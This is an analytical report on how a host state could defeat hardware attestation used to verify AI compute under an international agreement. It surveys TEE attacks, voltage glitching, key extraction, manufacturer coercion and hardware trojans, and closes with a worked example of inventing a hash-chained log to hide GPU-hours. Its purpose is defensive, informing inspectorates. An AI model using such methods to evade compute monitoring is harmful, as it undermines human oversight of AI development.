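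The host also has an advantage because it can learn about a flaw before the verifier does. Schlüter and colleagues told AMD about Fabricked on 3 August 2025. AMD released the update for its Zen 5 servers on 26 November and published its explanation on 14 April 2026. For more than four months, anyone with the update could compare it with the previous version and try to work out what it fixed, while a verifier had no public reason to reject the old version. The researchers acknowledge that cloud providers "may be the attackers", yet have to hear of a fix before their customers do because they install it. An inspectorate could shorten the interval by requiring each new version as soon as it is released, without waiting for the explanation.

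Mior will take longer to patch. Its platform firmware update has to go through the server makers, as with SKYFALL, so many machines will probably remain exposed into 2027.

### What has to be in the server

A host that forges a measurement needs its tools in place when it creates the false state. DDRop's board, for example, must be on the memory bus when the protective write is dropped. Memory modules normally can't be removed from a running server, so the board will probably stay there as long as the doctored virtual machine runs, and an inspector who opens the server during that time could find it.

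Fabricked and Mior need altered firmware at boot. An inspector could read the motherboard's flash chip and compare its contents with the approved firmware. The host might restore the approved firmware once the server is running, but it would need the altered version again at the next boot. A TPM would also record the altered firmware, unless the host reset the TPM and replayed the measurements of an approved boot. Staleus leaves the least evidence, because the changed setting and the modified hypervisor in memory both disappear when the power goes off.

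The host also has to prepare every server it wants to misreport, and keep each one running while it answers the verifier's requests. A host that has stolen a server's key can instead remove its attack equipment and restore the server before signing the first false quote, so an inspector who then took the server apart would find approved hardware running approved firmware.

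## Voltage glitches and the keys of the processor's security core

AMD's attestation key never leaves the Secure Processor, so researchers made that processor malfunction for an instant and run their program instead of AMD's. They then extracted the secret from which the chip derives every version of the key.

### How a single error defeats a signature check

A processor works in steps of fixed length, and its circuits need a certain voltage to finish each step in time. If the voltage drops briefly, some circuits finish late, and the processor may continue with a wrong value or skip an instruction. The drop has to be large enough to cause an error without crashing the machine. Fault injection is the deliberate use of such errors, and voltage glitching is fault injection done by disturbing the supply voltage.

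Security code is an attractive target because it often comes down to one yes-or-no decision. Suppose a chip should run only its maker's firmware. Its permanent memory holds a hash of the maker's public key, 318 in this toy example. The key itself sits in a flash chip on the motherboard, next to the firmware. At startup the chip does the following:

1. It loads the key from flash and hashes it.
2. If the hash isn't 318, it stops.
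3. It uses the key to check the signature on the firmware.
4. It runs the firmware.

The host puts its own public key, whose hash is 745, in the flash chip and signs its own firmware with the matching private key. Normally the security core stops at step 2. If a glitch makes it continue, step 3 approves the host's firmware without a second glitch, because the signature matches the host's key.

Glitches rarely work the first time, but the chip starts afresh after every reset, so the host can automate the attempts. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, the chance of at least one success in N attempts is 1 − (1 − p)^N. On one AMD server chip, researchers measured p at 0.129% and made about 1,100 attempts an hour. If the attempts were independent, the chance of success would be 76% after one hour and 99.9% after five. A machine's owner can leave the equipment running overnight, though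 a thief may not have five hours.

### Plundervolt and VoltPillager

In *Plundervolt*, Murdock, Oswald and colleagues showed that software alone could cause such errors inside SGX. Intel's Core processors had an undocumented setting that let an administrator lower the processor's voltage. The researchers lowered the voltage briefly while an enclave was running. SGX encrypted and authenticated the enclave's memory, but the error happened inside the processor, before the result reached memory, so these protections did not detect it.

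One wrong result can reveal an RSA key. RSA relies on two secret prime numbers, p and q, whose product n is public. To save time, many programs compute a signature once modulo p and once modulo q, then combine the two halves.

Let p = 5, q = 11 and n = 55, and suppose the correct signature on some message is 24, which leaves a remainder of 4 when divided by 5 and 2 when divided by 11. A glitch changes the 4 to 1, and the program combines the remainders 1 and 2 into the faulty signature 46. Both signatures leave the same remainder when divided by 11, so 11 divides their difference, 22. The greatest common divisor of 22 and 55 is 11, and 55 / 11 gives the other prime, 5. This calculation is still easy with primes hundreds of digits long, although nobody can factor their product by ordinary means. A variant of the method needs only the faulty signature.

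Murdock and colleagues recovered a 2,048-bit RSA key from a single faulty signature. They also extracted a key for AES, the standard encryption algorithm, in a couple of minutes. Both keys belonged to test enclaves running ordinary cryptographic code. They disturbed the instructions that SGX uses to derive keys and authenticate reports, but did not recover Intel's attestation key. They concluded that the attack affected every Core processor with SGX from the Skylake generation onwards.

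A parallel study, *V0LTpwn* (2019), also changed the results of enclave computations by lowering the voltage from software. Intel responded with updates that disabled software control of the voltage. *PMFault* (2023) explains that SGX attestation now also shows a remote verifier whether this control is disabled.

*VoltPillager* (Chen, Vasilakis and colleagues, 2020) bypassed the fix with hardware. The processor gets its power from a voltage regulator, a separate chip on the motherboard, and sends it messages over a small bus to set the voltage. These messages are not authenticated, so a device attached to the bus can send its own. The researchers built such a device for about $30.

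With this device, they recovered an RSA key from an enclave on a machine with the software setting turned off. They also attacked an unmodified sample program from Microsoft's Open Enclave project that encrypts files inside SGX. Producing a useful error took less than 15 seconds, and computing the AES key from it took about two minutes.

Intel replied in May 2020 that opening the case to tamper with the hardware was outside SGX's threat model, and that it would not address the issue further. On the attack's website, Chen and colleagues say a fix through microcode or new processors is unlikely. They advise anyone who distrusts their cloud provider to use software defences, such as running computations more than once. An inspectorate's logging program could, for example, compute each signature twice and release it only if the results match. This would stop the toy attack above, unless the host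 also made the processor skip the comparison.

Chen and colleagues tested seventh- and ninth-generation Intel processors for desktops and small PCs. On some servers, the host may not need to attach a device. *PMFault* reached the voltage regulator on a Supermicro server board through the management controller, a small computer that administrators use to run a server remotely. Lowering the voltage this way caused errors in SGX enclaves despite Intel's fix.

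None of these studies extracted Intel's attestation key. A host has more direct ways to get it, such as TEE.fail. Glitching matters more on AMD's servers, where watching the memory bus doesn't reveal the VCEK.

### Running custom code on AMD's Secure Processor

The Secure Processor signs attestation reports, manages the keys that encrypt each guest's memory, and runs AMD's built-in TPM. All three depend on the first program it runs at startup, which is stored in permanent memory that AMD can't update. That program checks AMD's public key much as the toy chip did.

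Buhren, Krachenfels and colleagues (2021), in *One Glitch to Rule Them All*, glitched this check on AMD's Zen 1, Zen 2 and Zen 3 EPYC server processors. Like the VoltPillager team, they sent their own commands to the voltage regulator. They could tell from outside the chip whether an attempt had worked, because the chip continued loading firmware only after a success. The microcontroller and flash programmer they used cost about $42 together.

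| Processor | Successes in the final tests | Success rate per attempt |
|---|---:|---:|
| EPYC 7281 (Zen 1) | 36 of 18,309 | 0.197% |
| EPYC 7272 (Zen 2) | 6 of 3,467 | 0.173% |
| EPYC 72F3 (Zen 3) | 6 of 4,653 | 0.129% |

Each attempt took just over three seconds. The researchers report average waits from 13.5 minutes on Zen 1 to 46.5 minutes on Zen 3, although the rates in the table imply about 27 and 41 minutes. The successes were unevenly spread, so the paper gives no reliable worst case. Before these tests, each processor needed about 30 minutes of manual work and then an automated search, which first succeeded in less than six hours. For a host, the whole job would take about a day.

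Buhren and colleagues describe two ways to use this access. In the first, the attacker installs altered firmware that decrypts a guest's memory on request. The researchers did this on a Zen 2 server with the latest firmware then available. The altered firmware doesn't change the guest's measurement, so attestation still succeeds. Under an agreement, the host could run the approved logging program, pass every check and read the program's signing key from memory. The microcontroller is small enough to stay inside the server's case, where it can repeat the glitch at each start.

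In the second attack, the attacker extracts the chip's attestation keys and uses them to sign reports elsewhere. As proof, the researchers signed their paper's title with extracted keys, and anyone can check the signatures against public keys from AMD's server. An attacker could buy a processor just to extract its keys, but if an inspectorate accepted only listed chips, the host would have to glitch those. The researchers conclude that SEV's remote attestation "must be considered broken" on all three generations.

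### The secret behind every version of the key

Rejecting VCEKs from outdated firmware no longer protects a verifier once an attacker has the secret behind all the versions.

AMD derives the key with a chain of hashes. Firmware version numbers run from 0 to 255, but suppose they run only from 0 to 5. For version 5, the chip uses the secret as it is. For version 4 it hashes the secret once, for version 3 twice, and so on. Version 3 firmware therefore receives the secret hashed twice. It can hash that value again to get the value for version 2, but it can't undo a hash to get the value for version 4.

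The first program reads the version number from the header of the firmware it is about to load. Normally the number is reliable because AMD's signature covers the header. But Buhren and colleagues had made the chip accept firmware they had signed themselves, so they could write any number in the header. They chose 255, so the chip applied no hashes and passed the secret itself to their program. They used the secret to calculate the VCEK of their Zen 3 processor for every possible combination of firmware versions.

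Suppose AMD fixes a flaw like Fabricked in version 24, and the inspectorate announces that it will reject anything older. The host leaves version 20 on its server, calculates the key for version 24 and signs a report that gives the version as 24. The inspectorate asks AMD's server for that chip's version 24 certificate and receives a genuine one. The signature matches, so the report looks exactly like one from a patched server.

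The same method would work for every later update without the host having to touch the chip again, because the secret is fused into the silicon and AMD can't replace it.

Buhren and colleagues propose deriving the key from a hash of the firmware instead of its version number. An attacker's firmware would then receive its own unique key, which it couldn't use to imitate AMD's firmware. But every update would change the key, even if it fixed no security problem. Firmware could also no longer produce keys for older versions, which SEV-SNP currently allows.

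### faulTPM: the same glitch against the built-in TPM

AMD's built-in TPM encrypts the data it stores in the flash chip with keys derived from a secret unique to the processor. In *faulTPM* (2023), Jacob, Werling and colleagues glitched the Secure Processor, extracted the value needed to derive those keys, and decrypted all of the TPM's stored state. The attack worked on a Zen 3 laptop and on Zen 2 and Zen 3 desktop processors.

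The equipment cost just under $200, more than half of it for probes that made soldering unnecessary. With practice, the researchers needed two to three hours for a new device. Once they had a processor's secret, they could read the flash again and decrypt its latest contents in about 15 minutes without glitching the processor again.

An attacker who can decrypt the TPM's storage can obtain a key without the right register values or PIN. Jacob and colleagues demonstrated this by unlocking a BitLocker disk. They estimate that guessing a typical four-digit PIN would take half a second, compared with 3.5 days when a separate TPM limits the number of guesses.

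The researchers did not forge a quote, but their attack exposes any private key that the TPM stores or seals, which would include an attestation key. With that key, the host could sign quotes on a laptop, using any register values and reset count it chose. It would no longer have to reset the TPM and replay a boot, or explain the extra reset.

Jacob and colleagues recommended separate TPMs for private keys because they knew of no attack that had exposed the full state of one. Werling and colleagues later advised using built-in TPMs, which guards against resets. Neither kind is safe for an inspectorate, because the host can reset a separate TPM, or extract a built-in one's keys in a few hours and keep them permanently.

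Better hardware could make glitching harder. According to Jacob and colleagues, Intel has added fault-detection circuits to the security engine that runs its built-in TPM. Buhren and colleagues consider voltage detectors promising, but warn that some glitches may escape them and that electromagnetic pulses can cause errors without tampering with the power supply.

### Extracting the root secret by software alone

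To glitch its servers, a host would have to open the case of each one. In *Insecure Despite Proven Updated*, Shen and Qin (2026) avoided this step on EPYC Milan, the Zen 3 server processors with which AMD introduced SEV-SNP. They needed administrator access and the ability to rewrite the motherboard's firmware, which a host can rewrite remotely through the management controller.

The attack first required running custom code on the Secure Processor. AMD had encrypted some of Milan's firmware, and the chip checked the signature on the encrypted file but did not verify the decrypted program. An attacker who could change the decryption key could therefore change the program without invalidating the signature. The key was protected only by a secret shared by all Milan chips, so extracting the secret from one chip was enough to attack the others.

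Decrypting a program with the wrong key produces gibberish. Shen and Qin tried different keys until the first instruction of the gibberish happened to be a jump to code they had placed elsewhere in memory. The search took a few minutes on average. They call this step MilanLaunchy.

AMD had disclosed the flaw in 2021, with few technical details. It stopped distributing encrypted firmware for Milan and raised the version number, but it couldn't change the first program the chip runs, which is in permanent memory and still accepts the old firmware. An attacker could load that firmware and take control, but the chip would then supply only the key material for the lowest version. Up to this point, AMD's versioning worked as intended.

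The second step, BadFuse, defeated it. The root secret is stored in fuses, which the chip can change from 0 to 1 but never back. The first program blocks all reading of these fuses before it loads any other firmware, but AMD had not blocked writing to them. Shen and Qin could therefore set a fuse to 1, restart the server and see whether the VCEK had changed. If it had, the fuse must have been 0 before.

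With a secret of only four bits, 0110, the attack would go like this:

| Fuse set to 1 | Does the VCEK change? | Original bit |
|---|---|---:|
| First | Yes | 0 |
| Second | No | 1 |
| Third | No | 1 |
| Fourth | Yes | 0 |

Recovering the real 256-bit secret takes 256 restarts, which at five minutes each would take about 21 hours unattended. The researchers found a second method, in which the attacker burns a hash of their own public key into fuses that the chip checks before AMD's built-in hash. The chip then accepts the attacker's firmware with the version number 255 and passes it the root secret, as in the glitch attack.

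Both methods change the chip permanently, which might help an inspector. The first sets every fuse that held the secret to 1, so the chip can no longer produce a signature that matches AMD's certificate. The host still can, because it has a copy of the original secret. An inspector who started the server with trusted software and requested a report directly from the chip should notice the mismatch. The second method leaves a foreign key's hash in the fuses, whereas voltage glitching leaves neither of these traces.

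Shen and Qin reported BadFuse to AMD on 8 April 2026. Three weeks later AMD replied that it saw no need to act, because the attack first requires MilanLaunchy, which exploits a flaw AMD had already disclosed. This argument is weak because AMD's 2021 response left that flaw in the chips and relied on version numbers to contain it, and BadFuse makes the version numbers meaningless.

### Which processors have a published attack

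| Processors | Voltage glitching | Software alone |
|---|---|---|
| AMD Zen 1 | Attestation key for the original SEV | The same key, through firmware flaws |
| AMD Zen 2 | Attestation key for the original SEV; built-in TPM's state | No key extraction in these studies |
| AMD Zen 3 | Root secret behind the VCEK; built-in TPM's state | Root secret, on EPYC Milan |
| AMD Zen 4 and Zen 5 | No attack in these studies | No key extraction in these studies |
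| Intel Core with SGX, Skylake to ninth generation | Keys from test and sample enclaves | Keys from test enclaves, until Intel's fix |

The Intel studies don't cover the current Xeon servers that TEE.fail attacked. On Zen 4 and Zen 5, the host can still forge measurements with attacks such as Staleus and Mior, even if it can't extract the VCEK.

Some evidence suggests that newer AMD processors are more resistant to attack. Shen and Qin found that Zen 4 and Zen 5 also check a hash of the decrypted firmware, which blocks MilanLaunchy. An inspectorate can't tell from this finding whether an attacker with another way in could write to the fuses, or whether a voltage glitch would still work. Jacob and colleagues wrote in 2023 that a hardware fix for glitching could arrive in the next generation at the earliest, but that was a forecast made without testing the new chips.

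An inspectorate should therefore refuse Zen 3 and older AMD servers, but it can't treat newer ones as safe just because nobody has published an attack. Buhren and colleagues broke AMD's then-current generation with inexpensive equipment. And when AMD disclosed the decryption flaw in its Milan processors in November 2021, any intelligence agency could read the bulletin and start looking for a way to exploit it, four and a half years before the public learned of one in May 2026.

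## What a state can do beyond the published attacks

A published attack sets an upper limit on what a state must spend to do the same thing. Buhren and colleagues glitched the root secret out of a Zen 3 server with about $42 of equipment, so no state needs to pay more than that for the tools. Nobody has published a way to extract the VCEK from AMD's newest servers, but that doesn't establish a minimum cost for doing it. An intelligence agency may already have a method, or it may have tried and failed.

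Researchers have publicly demonstrated some of the relevant techniques, and leaked documents record that US agencies worked on others. Everything else is inference from states' money, staff and legal power.

*Securing AI Model Weights*, a report by Nevo, Karpur and colleagues at the US research institute RAND, gives rough estimates of those resources. It sorts attackers into five operational capacities. The highest, OC5, covers the top-priority operations of the world's most capable cyber institutions. Such an operation could have about 1,000 people with expertise years ahead of the public state of the art, last for years, cost up to $1 billion, and use infrastructure and access that the state had built up over decades. For a host with 10,000 servers, $1 billion comes to $100,000 per server.

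The RAND team was considering thieves who want an AI company's models. Its list of attack routes, which Nevo's *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* repeats, includes bribery, extortion, armed break-in and military takeover. A host needs none of these to reach its own servers, so it could spend nearly the whole OC5 budget on attacking the chips. But OC5 is a planning category, not evidence that any agency has spent that much on attestation keys.

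### Opening the chip

The key extractions described so far were all done without opening the chip's packaging. Invasive analysis begins by dissolving the packaging with acid so that the silicon can be seen under a microscope. The analyst can then lower a fine needle onto one of the chip's internal wires, usually in the bus between the processor and memory, and record the signals it carries. A chip can encrypt the data it stores, but its processor has to decrypt the data before using it, and a needle on a wire that carries the decrypted data can record it.

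In 1995, chip makers began covering their chips with a mesh of fine wires. If somebody breaks a wire, the chip detects the break when it next starts and overwrites its keys. Analysts get past the mesh with a focused ion beam workstation, which resembles an electron microscope but can also cut, and can deposit metal or insulation to within a few tens of nanometres. An analyst can use it to cut a hole through the mesh and repair or bypass the wires around the hole. These machines are common in physics and materials laboratories and rent for about $100 an hour, according to *Tamper Resistance*, a chapter in a security engineering textbook (Anderson, 2020).

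An analyst can disturb a chip without touching its wires by aiming a laser at a transistor. The light makes the transistor conduct, which can flip a bit or spoil a calculation. The effect is similar to a voltage glitch, but the analyst can choose which part of the chip to disturb. Layers of metal now cover the front of most chips, so analysts work from the back with infrared light, which passes through silicon. A laser can also read data from a chip, because the extra current it causes depends on whether the transistor was already on.

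Some methods read the stored data directly. In 2016 Courbon, Skorobogatov and Woods found how to automate reading a chip's permanent memory with a scanning electron microscope. Anderson writes that analysts can now copy the whole memory of a typical smartcard chip with perhaps half a dozen wrong bits. If the chip encrypts that memory, they still have to work out how the encryption works.

### Tarnovsky's attack on an Infineon chip

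Christopher Tarnovsky, a former US Army security specialist who ran a chip-analysis company, demonstrated the needle method in February 2010. His target was a chip from the Infineon family that includes the company's TPMs. According to Redmondmag's *Black Hat* (2010), he bought chips in bulk for pennies apiece to learn how they were built. He stripped them layer by layer, photographed each layer, and stacked the pictures in Photoshop to plan a route through an intact chip. Then he bridged the mesh, made holes 3 microns across, and put a needle on the data bus inside the processor core. CBS News' *PC Security Chip Hacked* adds that he had to get around traps in the chip's software.

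The project took six months. Once Tarnovsky had worked out the technique, he needed six or seven hours for each further chip. Redmondmag puts the commercial price of such work at about $200,000, and LinuxSecurity's *Infineon SLE66 Chip Cracked By Expert At Black Hat Conference* gives the microscope's retail price as about $70,000.

The press reports give no count of the chips he ruined. A host could buy practice chips on the open market and ruin as many as it liked. A mistake on a TPM from the inspectorate's list would be more serious, because it would destroy a key that the host can't replace, and the host would have to explain the dead TPM.

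Tarnovsky read almost all of the chip's code and said he could reach every key on it. He didn't forge a quote, but his claim strongly suggests that he could have, because a TPM must hold either its attestation key or the key that decrypts it.

Infineon replied that it had known such an attack was possible, that few people had the skill for it, and that "you are just attacking one computer". A host would have to attack many computers. At seven hours each, 10,000 TPMs would take 70,000 hours, which is eight years on one workstation or about ten months on ten. At the rent Anderson quotes, the machine time would cost about $7 million, well within an OC5 budget. Staff would probably be the tighter limit, since Anderson describes skilled reverse engineers as the scarce resource.

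In 2010, Tarnovsky wasn't sure that the technique would work on other companies' TPMs. Two years later he announced a talk, *Attacking TPM Part 2*, about a TPM from STMicroelectronics, and promised to show how insecure such devices were.

### Keys read from a chip's own light

Transistors give off a few photons when they switch. Anderson recounts how Ferrigno and Hlavac used this light in 2008 to read AES keys from a microcontroller. They needed an expensive photon counter, the chip was already outdated, and they doubted that the method would work on features smaller than 120 nanometres.

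A year later Skorobogatov, a colleague of Anderson's at Cambridge, used a detector sold to amateur astronomers to read an AES key from a modern programmable chip with 130-nanometre features. Anderson had advised the manufacturer on that chip's defences in 2001, and they included countermeasures against every attack the designers then knew. Chips in servers covered by a ten-year agreement would likewise have to withstand attacks invented after the parties signed.

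Both studies recovered encryption keys, but neither extracted a signing key from a TPM. The light has since become useful in combination with other methods. When a chip is too big to reverse-engineer completely, analysts can use the light it emits during a cryptographic operation to decide where to aim a laser or place a probe.

### How far the old results carry over

Tarnovsky (2010) reports in *Deconstructing a 'Secure' Processor* that security chips at the time had features smaller than 220 nanometres. Anderson reports that in 2019 most smartcard chips had features of about 90 nanometres, the smallest had features of about 65, and chips with 40-nanometre features had been announced. A separate TPM is essentially a smartcard chip with a different interface. Attack tools have kept up with this modest shrinkage. Ion beams can resolve details smaller than 10 nanometres, and researchers have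 used lasers to cause faults in chips with 28-nanometre features.

Anderson's estimates have moved back and forth. The 2001 edition of the textbook held that no known technology could keep a skilled and determined attacker out of a smartcard. By 2007, an attacker could expect to spend a year and more than $1 million without being certain of success. In the 2020 edition, Anderson wrote that attackers were catching up again and expected the price of cloning a card to fall through the tens of thousands of dollars, perhaps into the thousands. A state could therefore probably extract the keys from most separate TPMs.

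Server processors and AI chips have much finer circuits. *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (Petrie, 2025) points out that the features of chips made with processes below 7 nanometres are too small for the most common ion beam tools to edit. This is a real obstacle for a university but less of one for a state, because equipment makers keep building finer instruments so that chip makers can examine their own newest products.

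Instead of editing a working processor, a state might be able to read the root secret from the fuses where AMD stores it. Anderson describes how analysts can grind a chip down layer by layer until its fuses are visible under a chemical stain. This destroys the chip, so Anderson considers the method of limited interest when each device has a different key. That makes sense for a phone, because the attacker usually needs the phone's processor to decrypt the owner's data.

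An attestation key is different because it stays just as useful after the processor is gone. The host could extract a listed processor's root secret, destroying the chip in the process, and keep signing reports in its name from a laptop. This is only an inference so far, since nobody has published such an extraction from a current server processor, and the manufacturer may have scrambled the fused values. *Physical Attacks on Tamper Resistance* (2011), a workshop talk from Cambridge, also notes that invasive attacks leave evidence or destroy the device. An inspector who asked to see that processor running would catch the host.

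### What leaked documents record

In March 2015 The Intercept (2015) published documents from the NSA whistleblower Edward Snowden about the Trusted Computing Base Jamboree, a secret annual conference that the CIA had sponsored since 2006. One is the abstract of a 2010 talk, posted as *TPM Vulnerabilities to Power Analysis and An Exposed Exploit to Bitlocker* (2015). Power analysis is a side-channel attack that recovers a key from changes in the current a chip draws.

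The speakers wrote that they had used publicly known attacks of this kind on the RSA code in TPMs from five manufacturers, and that they had extracted a key from the radiation of a TPM still on its motherboard. They also announced an unpublished attack that yielded private-key information from a recording of a single operation.

The speakers described a use for such keys that is close to the treaty case. Suppose BitLocker has sealed a disk key to the register value 969. Someone who has the TPM's private key can open the sealed package, change 969 to 522 and seal it again. The TPM will then release the disk key after a tampered boot that produces the value 522. In the speakers' case study, altering BitLocker's encrypted data kept software from detecting changes to the computer's firmware.

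The abstract is good evidence that people working with US intelligence were attacking TPM keys in 2010, nine years before Moghimi and colleagues published their timing attack. But it only announces a talk, and doesn't name the five manufacturers or give times or success rates. Nothing in it shows that an agency used the method in an operation.

Schneier (2015), in *Can the NSA Break Microsoft's BitLocker?*, doesn't conclude that the NSA can decrypt any BitLocker disk it seizes, because power analysis works only on a chip that is running and has the key inside. That limit protects the owner of a laptop that is switched off, but a host can keep its own TPM running on a workbench for months.

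Another abstract, *Secure Key Extraction by Physical De-Processing of Apple's A4 Processor* (2015), is about invasive analysis. Apple had put the same key into every A4 processor, so a key found by destroying some chips would work on the others. The researchers promised to report their progress in locating the key and described what they could do "if successful". The abstract records only an attempt, and The Intercept notes that the files don't reveal how well the work on Apple's encryption went.

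Researchers from Sandia National Laboratories, which the US government funds, presented Apple research at the conference. According to Anderson, the first report of reading a chip's voltages with a laser also came from Sandia, in 1995. Cambridge began developing cheap optical probing about six years later.

The money involved was modest. The Intercept's *Black Budget* (2015) reproduces pages on a project called Analysis of Target Systems, which worked on defeating commercial security products and paid for hardware reverse engineering, among other things. It had more than 200 staff and requested $34.3 million for 2013, when it planned to develop new capabilities against 50 commercial products. Even if the entire request was for that work, it would come to less than $700,000 per product, under a thousandth of RAND's ceiling for an OC5 operation. It is unclear from the pages whether TPMs or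 server processors were among the 50.

All of this evidence comes from Snowden's documents, so it is American and ends in 2013. The lack of similar documents from China or Russia is only weak evidence that their agencies do less.

### A manufacturer under orders

A state with power over the manufacturer can forge attestation reports without laboratory work. Suppose the inspectorate's list includes an AMD processor numbered 4471. The host's government creates a key pair on a laptop and orders AMD to certify the public key as processor 4471's VCEK for the latest firmware. The host can then sign any report it likes, and the certificate chain ends at AMD's real root key.

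The real processor 4471 would still sign with its own VCEK, so an inspector could expose the mismatch by requesting a report directly from the chip, as with BadFuse. Comparing certificates over time would help less, because the VCEK legitimately changes with each firmware version.

An order to hand over a genuine key would be harder to notice, because there would be no false certificate for anyone to find. Documents show that Intel keeps copies of the root keys behind its PCKs and that AMD keeps the seeds for cloud companies' substitute keys, but it is an inference that a government could obtain them by secret order.

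Governments have tried to influence or rob the makers of security products before. Anderson, Schneier and The Intercept describe these cases:

| Company or product | What the government did | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Clipper, an encryption chip | The US proposed it in 1993 with an FBI key built in | A researcher found a way around the FBI's access, and another chip replaced it |
| Microsoft's BitLocker | The FBI pressed Microsoft in 2005 to add a back door | Schneier believes the FBI failed |
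| RSA, a security company | The NSA paid it $10 million to use a random number standard that seems to have contained an NSA trapdoor | RSA's tools, which many technology companies licensed, used the standard |
| Gemalto, the largest maker of SIM cards | The NSA and its British counterpart GCHQ broke into its networks | They stole the keys of millions of SIM cards |
| Apple's iPhone | The FBI demanded a special version of the phone's software in 2016 | The FBI got into the phone with another company's help |

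None of these cases involved an attestation key. Open pressure on Microsoft and Apple apparently achieved little, while a quiet payment and a break-in worked. The Gemalto theft is the closest precedent, because the agencies took the keys at the stage where the manufacturer loads them into its chips. It also shows that a state might steal keys from a manufacturer it can't legally compel.

Few states could give a chip manufacturer such an order. Intel, AMD and Nvidia, whose chips now dominate AI data centres, are American companies, so the US government is the obvious candidate. A Chinese inspectorate checking American servers would have to worry about an order to AMD, whereas an American inspectorate checking AMD servers in China would worry more about theft, bribery and laboratory attacks. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, argues that the concentration of chip manufacturing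 is temporary. As more countries make their own processors, more governments will be able to give such orders, which is one reason some writers want chips that both sides trust.

For a state that can use it, the manufacturer's signing key is far more useful than any single chip's key. Infineon's remark about attacking one computer doesn't apply, because whoever controls the signing key can impersonate any processor the company has certified. The host doesn't have to send technicians to 10,000 servers, and an inspector who opens them will find no interposer and no damaged chip. The main risk is exposure. If the order became public, customers everywhere would have reason to doubt the company's attestation, so a government would probably save this method for something it considered important.

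### Proving that a chip hides nothing

The manufacturer could also build in a hardware trojan, a hidden change to the chip's circuits that gives somebody access or control. A designer could add it to the plans, or the factory could add it during production without the designer's knowledge.

A trojan can be small and simple. For example, a doctored chip might generate k, the secret number used for each ECDSA signature, by encrypting a counter with a key that only one agency knows. Anyone who learns k can calculate the private key from the signature. The values of k would pass any ordinary test of randomness, but the agency could recover the chip's private key from a single quote by trying likely counter values.

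Anderson writes that hardware random number generators are usually proprietary and obscure, which makes it hard to check that a design is sound, let alone free of a subtle back door. His group once tested a card that gave the same result every time it was told to generate a new key pair. An outsider can't easily tell whether such a fault is deliberate.

Petrie suggests auditing the final design, then taking apart a random sample of the finished chips and photographing their circuits. If a fraction f of the chips carry the trojan, a sample of n chips misses it with probability (1 − f)^n. For example, if 100 of a host's 10,000 processors carry it, f is 1%, and a sample of 50 would miss all of them about 60% of the time. To reduce that to 5%, the inspectorate would have to destroy about 300 processors.

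If the trojan is in the design, every chip has it and a single sample is enough, provided the analysts recognise what they see. Comparing the photographs with the manufacturer's plans won't help, because the plans contain it too, so the analysts would have to understand the circuits themselves. Petrie estimates that a complete circuit for checking signatures needs about 40,000 transistors. Nvidia's H100 has 80 billion, so a trojan of that size would take up one in every two million.

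Proving that a chip contains no trojan requires examining all of it, which would be very expensive for a large processor. Anderson reports that laboratories in China charge 30 cents per logic gate to reverse-engineer a chip, or about $30,000 for a typical smartcard. At four transistors per gate, the H100 has the equivalent of 20 billion gates, which would cost $6 billion at that rate. The true cost might be much lower because a graphics processor repeats the same circuits many times, but analysts would still have to confirm that the copies were identical. An attacker, by contrast, needs to understand only the part of the chip that handles the key.

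Researchers who break security chips have shown that small changes to a circuit can expose its secrets. It is unknown whether a state has had such a change built into a commercial TPM or server processor. The abstracts on TPMs and Apple's A4 describe attacks on finished chips. One line in the 2013 budget pages describes a plan to help design "four additional enabled solutions" that would defeat data security systems used by intelligence targets. That could mean products weakened with their makers' help, but the pages don't define the term.

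## From a stolen key to a fabricated record: what it takes and what it costs

A host that has a server's attestation key can sign any quote in that server's name. But an agreement on AI would need more than quotes. The inspectorate would collect log entries from every server for years, and could compare them with each other and with information from other sources. The host would therefore have to invent a consistent history as well as produce signatures that are accepted.

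### What the key settles and what the host must invent

A verifier can check files that a machine measures while it runs, as well as the certificates and the launch measurement, as Imamura (2026) explains in *Attestable Audit*. The Linux kernel can log the path and hash of each file that programs open, and extend every entry into an append-only register. The verifier recomputes the register from the log and compares each logged file with a list.

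An inspectorate would add checks on the content of the logs.

| Check | What the host needs to pass it |
|---|---|
| The certificates lead back to the manufacturer | The key, whose certificates are genuine |
| The firmware is up to date | A key that belongs to an accepted version |
| The quote contains the verifier's random number | The key, to sign the number |
| The measurement matches the approved software | The key, to sign the approved value |
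| The event log reproduces the register | The key, and a log copied from an approved boot |
| The entries form an unbroken chain | Invented entries and a short calculation |
| Counters never skip or go back | Invented numbers that fit the entries |
| The times are plausible | Invented times that fit the entries and outside events |
| The logs of different machines agree | One invented story for all of them |

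With the key, the host can pass every check down to the event log without inventing anything. But programs on a real machine don't always open files in the same order, so 1,250 copies of one log would look odd. The host could avoid this by starting the approved software 1,250 times and keeping the log from each start.

A host that forges the measurement instead of stealing the key passes the same checks, because genuine hardware signs the false value. The doctored program then has to run on each server and write the false entries.

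Some designs compare measurements from two signers. In *Proof of Cloud* (2025), certain measurements appear in both the TPM's registers and the TDX quote, so a verifier can check that they match. A host that forged the TDX quote would also have to falsify the TPM's registers, for example by resetting the TPM and replaying an approved boot. The design also assumes that the cloud provider issues the certificate for the TPM's endorsement key, but under an agreement that provider would be the host or a company under its orders.

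### Inventing a history

A hash-chained log works much like a TPM's register, because each new value depends on everything before it. The toy function from the first section multiplies the old value by 31, adds the new entry and keeps the last three digits. Suppose a server ran three jobs that took 120, 640 and 85 GPU-hours (a GPU-hour is one GPU working for one hour), and the host wants to hide most of the second job.

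| Job | True entry | Chain value | False entry | Chain value |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 | 120 | 120 | 120 | 120 |
| 2 | 640 | 360 | 40 | 760 |
| 3 | 85 | 245 | 85 | 645 |

The host signs 645 instead of 245. Anyone who receives only the finished log will find the false chain as consistent as the true one.

The missing 600 GPU-hours are harder to explain. On a server with eight GPUs, they leave a gap of 75 hours, during which the log has to show the server idle, under repair or busy with something else. If the log also records temperature or power, those entries have to match that account. The host would probably do better to keep all 640 GPU-hours and change only the description of the job, for example from training a new model to answering users' questions.

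Large training runs are also harder to hide because their servers exchange data throughout. If server 17's log shows 40 GPU-hours while server 18's log shows several days of data exchange with it, the two logs contradict each other. The host therefore has to falsify the logs of every server that took part, which takes about 1,000 keys for a job that ran on 1,000 servers.

A program could generate all the false logs from one false schedule, so that they agree with each other. If each of 1,250 servers makes one entry a minute, they produce 1.8 million entries a day, which an ordinary processor core making 10,000 signatures a second would sign in three minutes. The host also has the true logs, including records of crashed jobs and failed disks, and can keep everything that doesn't reveal the hidden work. A thief who had stolen only the keys would have to make up those details.

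### Forgeries that researchers have made

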